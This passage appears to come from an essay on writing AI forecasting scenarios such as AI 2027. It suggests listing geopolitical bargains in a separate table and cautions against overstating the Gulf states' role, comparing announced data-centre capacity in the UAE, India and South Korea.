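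A simpler compromise would keep the single story and list the bargains separately. *AI 2027* already has many notes and appendices, so a one-page table of inputs, their holders and rough probabilities would have added little to its length. Only a bargain that changed a main character's decision would need to appear in the plot.

The method can also fail if writers use it only to correct the last omission. Since the deals of 2025, it has become common to describe the Gulf as a leading force in AI. Alexander's paper for the Baker Institute (2026) describes all six Gulf Cooperation Council states as "playing a major role", although most of the region's data-centre capacity is in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. A writer who responds by adding the UAE to every scenario may still miss the next newcomer. The Europe 2031 list gives India 5 GW of announced sites, the same as the UAE, and South Korea 4 GW.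 Writers should apply the same five steps to both countries and to their announcements, most of which are no closer to operation than the other 4.8 GW in Abu Dhabi.
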